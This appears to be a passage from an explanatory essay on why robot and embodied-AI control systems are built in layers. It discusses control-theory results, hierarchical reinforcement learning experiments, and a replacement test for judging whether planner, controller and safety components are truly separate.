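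The theorem assumes that this warning is longer than the planning loop's delay, bumps and bends are independent, and each loop handles only its own kind of disturbance. Under these conditions, some controller achieves the bound. Nakahira and colleagues add R = λT to represent the nerves, so that a slower nerve carries more information. The constant λ represents how much nerve the body can support.

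Suppose λ = 1, ε = 1, T_i = 0 and delays come in whole steps. The best reflex has a delay of one step and carries one bit, for an error of 1 + 1 = 2. With enough warning, the planning loop can take ten steps and carry ten bits, which adds only 0.001, for a total of 2.001. If both loops must have the same delay, the best choice is two steps, and the total error is 2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 2.67. Letting the delays differ therefore reduces the error by a quarter. With ten times the resources (λ = 10), the totals are 1.001 with different delays and 1.002 with equal ones, which is almost no difference. As with Helix, faster hardware weakens the case for separation.

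This argument has two limits when applied to robots. The theorem compares two unlike loops with two equal ones, not with a single loop, so it is a better argument for making layers different than for having layers at all. The formula R = λT describes nerve fibres, and nobody has shown that neural networks follow it, although larger networks also tend to be slower and more capable.

Nakahira and colleagues also tested whether the two errors add up. Four people steered along a winding trail on a screen, sometimes with bumps that jerked the wheel. The error with both bends and bumps correlated at 0.57 with the sum of the separate errors, and the two did not differ significantly. This is reasonable support for adding the errors, though the experiment was small. But the participants sat in a stable chair, so the bumps did not affect what they saw. On a real trail, bumps would also shake the rider's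 head, and the errors might no longer add up. A walking humanoid shakes its own cameras, so its designers can't assume its layers are independent.

### Deriving three layers from one problem

Engineers were building machines with layered control well before the robots of the 1990s. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) give the example of the Apollo spacecraft in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*. Guidance worked out a path, navigation estimated the craft's position and control operated the actuators. They think that similar layers appear in bacteria, power grids and the internet, largely through convergent evolution rather than deliberate design.

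They also show how to get three layers out of a single mathematical problem, which is to find a rule for the motors that achieves the goal and respects every physical limit. Their example is a small wheeled robot in a square room that has to visit a circle in the middle and then the top right corner. Solving everything at once is usually too hard, so they divide the problem:

1. Divide the room into a 14 × 14 grid and find a sequence of cells that visits both places. This step ignores how the robot moves.
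2. Draw a smooth path through those cells, using a simplified model of the robot.
3. Steer the real robot along the path as closely as possible, correcting many times a second.

Each step simplifies the problem by not requiring its answer to match the next step's exactly. The robot may then stray from the path, so the second step must leave room for error. If the steering can be off by 0.05, the path must stay at least 0.05 away from the walls. The planner therefore needs information about what the controller can do, as SayCan's planner did.

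Matni and colleagues call these choices "by no means unique" and write that the field lacks quantitative tools for deciding how many layers to use. Their method explains why dividing a hard problem helps, but it could equally produce two layers or five. Other researchers are developing the mathematics for narrower classes of machine, as in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025).

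### When a flat agent catches up

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to be cautious about the usual explanations. If an agent can observe everything relevant about the current state, a flat policy that makes a new decision at every step can be optimal. Layers then add nothing that a flat policy could not represent, so any benefit has to come from how agents learn or compute.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for that benefit with a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze, push a block out of its way, or push a block to a target. Layered agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

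They then trained a flat agent on batches in which 30% of the data came from the layered agent's experience and 70% from the flat agent's own attempts. With rewards added up over several steps, the flat agent did about as well as the layered agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the maze. The flat agent had been able to learn the behaviour but had not discovered it on its own.

The researchers gave flat agents, which make decisions at only one level, better ways to explore. One method alternated between an agent that pursued the reward and an agent that walked to random places. The other switched among five agents that all pursued the reward. Each method matched the layered agents on three of the four tasks. Most of the advantage of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploring for longer in one direction rather than from making decisions at two levels.

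However, agents with separate networks for their different policies consistently did better than agents that combined the policies in one network, and this was true of the flat methods as well. As with the mouse in Minecraft, keeping the jobs apart helped even when neither controlled the other.

The result applies only partly to current systems. Most current VLAs learn mainly from recordings, and Hu and colleagues' controller did not learn during its trials, so better exploration can't explain why their planner helped. Nachum and colleagues also tested only a few designs and did not examine whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks, which is much of what a planner does for a robot today. But their method is still a good one. They gave the flat agent what the layers were supposed to provide and checked whether the gap in performance closed. Researchers are still trying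 to do without the layers, for example in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025), which cites Nachum and colleagues' study.

### Can anything be called layered?

A sceptic could argue that the recurrence comes from how people describe these systems. Any network has earlier and later stages, and any program has parts that run more often than others, so someone looking for two separate parts can find them in almost any system. Simon raised a similar worry in 1962, when he suggested that complex systems without a hierarchy may exist but that people might fail to notice or understand them.

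The worry is justified in this field. Hu and colleagues include π0.5 in their list of hierarchical systems, although a single network generates both its subtasks and its movements. Figure calls for "a single learning system" in the same announcement that divides Helix 02 into three systems. Gat quotes Hartley, who found the ranking of behaviours in subsumption sometimes "completely artificial".

The claim that embodied AI systems separate planning, control and safety checking needs a test that some systems would fail. It is reasonable to count two components as separate if a team can replace one with a substitute that does the same job, leave the other unchanged, and keep most of the system's performance.

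| Boundary | What is known about replacing one side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3T: planner and sequencer | Bonasso's group often left the planner out | Separate |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5: planner and VLA | Google changed the planner and kept the VLA | Separate |
| HiSTEVE: planner and VLA | The planner is a general-purpose GPT-4o | Probably separate |
| HiSTEVE: detector and VLA | The detector uses the VLA's internal representations | Not separate |
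| Helix: S2 and S1 | A new S2 would need joint training with S1 | Not separate |
| π0.5: subtasks and actions | One network produces both | Not separate |
| DRIVE AV: network and classical stack | The network changes daily without new verification of the stack | Separate |

The test therefore rejects some systems whose diagrams look layered. It can also reject part of a system and accept the rest, as it does with HiSTEVE. "Most of the performance" is a vague threshold, but the clear cases don't depend on its exact value. Hu and colleagues could swap one thinking Gemini planner for another with little effect, whereas Helix's S1 could not use the output of a new S2 at all.

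Replacing a component tests whether it is separate from the others, but not whether one component can overrule another. To test for an override, engineers could make the planner or driving network keep outputting a forbidden command and check whether the machine still blocks it. No such test seems to be public for Waymo or DRIVE AV, so the evidence that they have independent vetoes comes largely from the companies' own descriptions.
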